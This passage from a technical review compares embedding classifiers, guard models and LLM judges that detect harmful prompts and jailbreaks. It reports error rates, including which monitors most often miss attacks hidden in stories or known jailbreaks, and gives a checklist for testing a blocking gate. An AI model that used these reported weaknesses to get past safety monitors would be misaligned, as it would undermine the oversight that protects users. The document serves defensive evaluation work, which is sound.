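The platform can change its policy by relabelling cases. In the test, a policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the dataset's 50,000 posts. Average precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% for CaseLaw, but from 77.2% to 65.1% for a fine-tuned language model. The fine-tuned model had presumably learned the old labels, while CaseLaw received the new ones. The platform would still have to relabel the roughly 8,000 affected posts in CaseLaw's library.

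Raw distances contribute less to these results than one would expect from the design. When Lu and colleagues embedded the original posts, precision and recall were only 65 to 69% on a test set that was half safe and half unsafe. Both reached 85 to 88% when a separate language model first extracted the suspicious phrases, the main claim and the topic. That model had trained on 100,000 annotated posts, so the paper's term "training-free" applies only to later policy changes.

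Other systems give retrieval a smaller role. TikTok uses it alongside ordinary classifiers to respond quickly to new harmful trends, according to *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025). *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) retrieves the ten closest moderated posts for each label and gives them as examples to a larger model, which makes the decision. A misleading neighbour therefore affects the result less than it would if the neighbours voted on the label.

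### Comparisons with guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify texts as safe or unsafe. In several direct comparisons in earlier sections, small classifiers on frozen sentence embeddings performed as well as larger language models or slightly worse, on tasks where the classifiers had been trained on data for that task.

Some published comparisons favour embeddings by a much wider margin. *GuardNet* (2026) cites an NVIDIA study in which a random forest on sentence embeddings reached an F1 of 0.960 on a set of jailbreak prompts, while Meta's small PromptGuard model reached 0.303. But PromptGuard's successor scored 0.591 on the test where the classifier from *The Mirror Design Pattern* reached 0.921 without embeddings. Such gaps may reflect how poorly an off-the-shelf guard fits a particular test more than the quality of embeddings.

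Guard models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained a guard based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 had an F1 of 88.0 on that dataset but 82.9 and 70.4 on two others.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) reports a larger drop for a simple probe on pooled hidden states. The probe scored an F1 of 73.5 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, when trained on ToxicChat and 53.3 when trained on another dataset. A 35-million-parameter probe that learned which tokens and layers to use scored 72.9 when trained on that other dataset, compared with 70.8 for the guard model WildGuard and 68.3 for GPT-4.

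Some guards catch far fewer harmful prompts when the harmless ones sound dangerous, but others don't. Llorente-Saguer reports that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, Google's ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15 to 31% when they were the dangerous-sounding ones from XSTest. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every combination of datasets. By comparison, the filters that Schwarz set to catch 95% of AdvBench blocked most of the harmless requests in his matched pairs.

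Speed is a less certain advantage for sentence encoders than their size suggests. *Reflex-Guard* claims to be much faster than Llama Guard 2, but it takes the figure of 255 milliseconds for that model from earlier work. Measurements of other guards are much lower:

| System | Delay per text | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder with logistic regression | 53 ms on average, 41 ms median | *Reflex-Guard* |
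| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 29 ms | *RealGuard* (2026) |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 62 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 50–90 ms | Llorente-Saguer |
| Llama Guard 3, run before the chatbot | 97 ms extra | Meyoyan and Del Corro |
| Pooled probe on the chatbot's hidden states | 3 ms extra | Meyoyan and Del Corro |

The rows come from different hardware and texts of different lengths, so they cannot show which system is fastest. A small encoder still needs far less memory and computation than a guard model. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's test, adding the guard model raised graphics memory use from 6.5 gigabytes for the chatbot alone to 22.8. A team that runs its own chatbot can avoid nearly all of the extra delay by probing the chatbot's hidden states, but these are usually not accessible through another company's service.

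### Language models as judges

A stronger model that checks escalated texts also makes mistakes. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on the same data as their probes. Eight other prompts did not significantly improve the models' performance.

| Error rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chosen hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
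| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model, missed more attacks than Flash in every row but raised fewer false alarms. Flash was much better than the probe at recognising attacks hidden in a story, but worse on known jailbreaks. Combining Flash and the probe can help because their weaknesses differ. Newer language models may make fewer errors than these 2025 models, but a team still has to test them on its own independently labelled texts, because labels copied from a faulty judge would hide the judge's mistakes.

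### What to measure before a score may block anything

A team that wants to block texts using an embedding score needs at least the following measurements, all taken at the threshold it plans to use.

1. **How common harm is.** People should label a random sample of live traffic. Without this share, nobody can say how many alarms will be right.
2. **False alarms on ordinary traffic.** If 3,000 randomly chosen harmless requests produce no false alarm, the true rate is probably below 0.1% (with 95% confidence). A few hundred requests can't establish this.
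3. **Errors on difficult pairs.** The test needs harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and a form, as well as reversals such as "withhold" and "administer" if the gate checks instructions.
4. **Errors on unfamiliar texts.** These should include new sources, long documents, encoded text and every language that users write in, with a separate result for each. An average would have hidden *Reflex-Guard*'s complete failure on DrAttack.
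5. **The score of a word-count classifier.** If it does as well as the probe on the same data, the team has no evidence that the embedding contributes anything.
6. **Resistance to deliberate attacks.** The attackers should know how the gate works and have time to adapt. Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe.
7. **Behaviour on live traffic.** The gate should first run without blocking anything, so that people can check its alarms and count how many texts it would escalate each day.
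8. **Harmful texts that get through.** Random checks of allowed traffic find few of these. In the base-rate example, 1,000 allowed requests contain on average only half a harmful one, so the team also has to send known harmful texts through the gate.

The team has to repeat the error measurements whenever it changes the encoder, the pooling, the instruction or the labelling policy. If the false-alarm rate is too high for blocking, the score may still be good enough to choose texts for review, as long as it catches most of the harmful ones.
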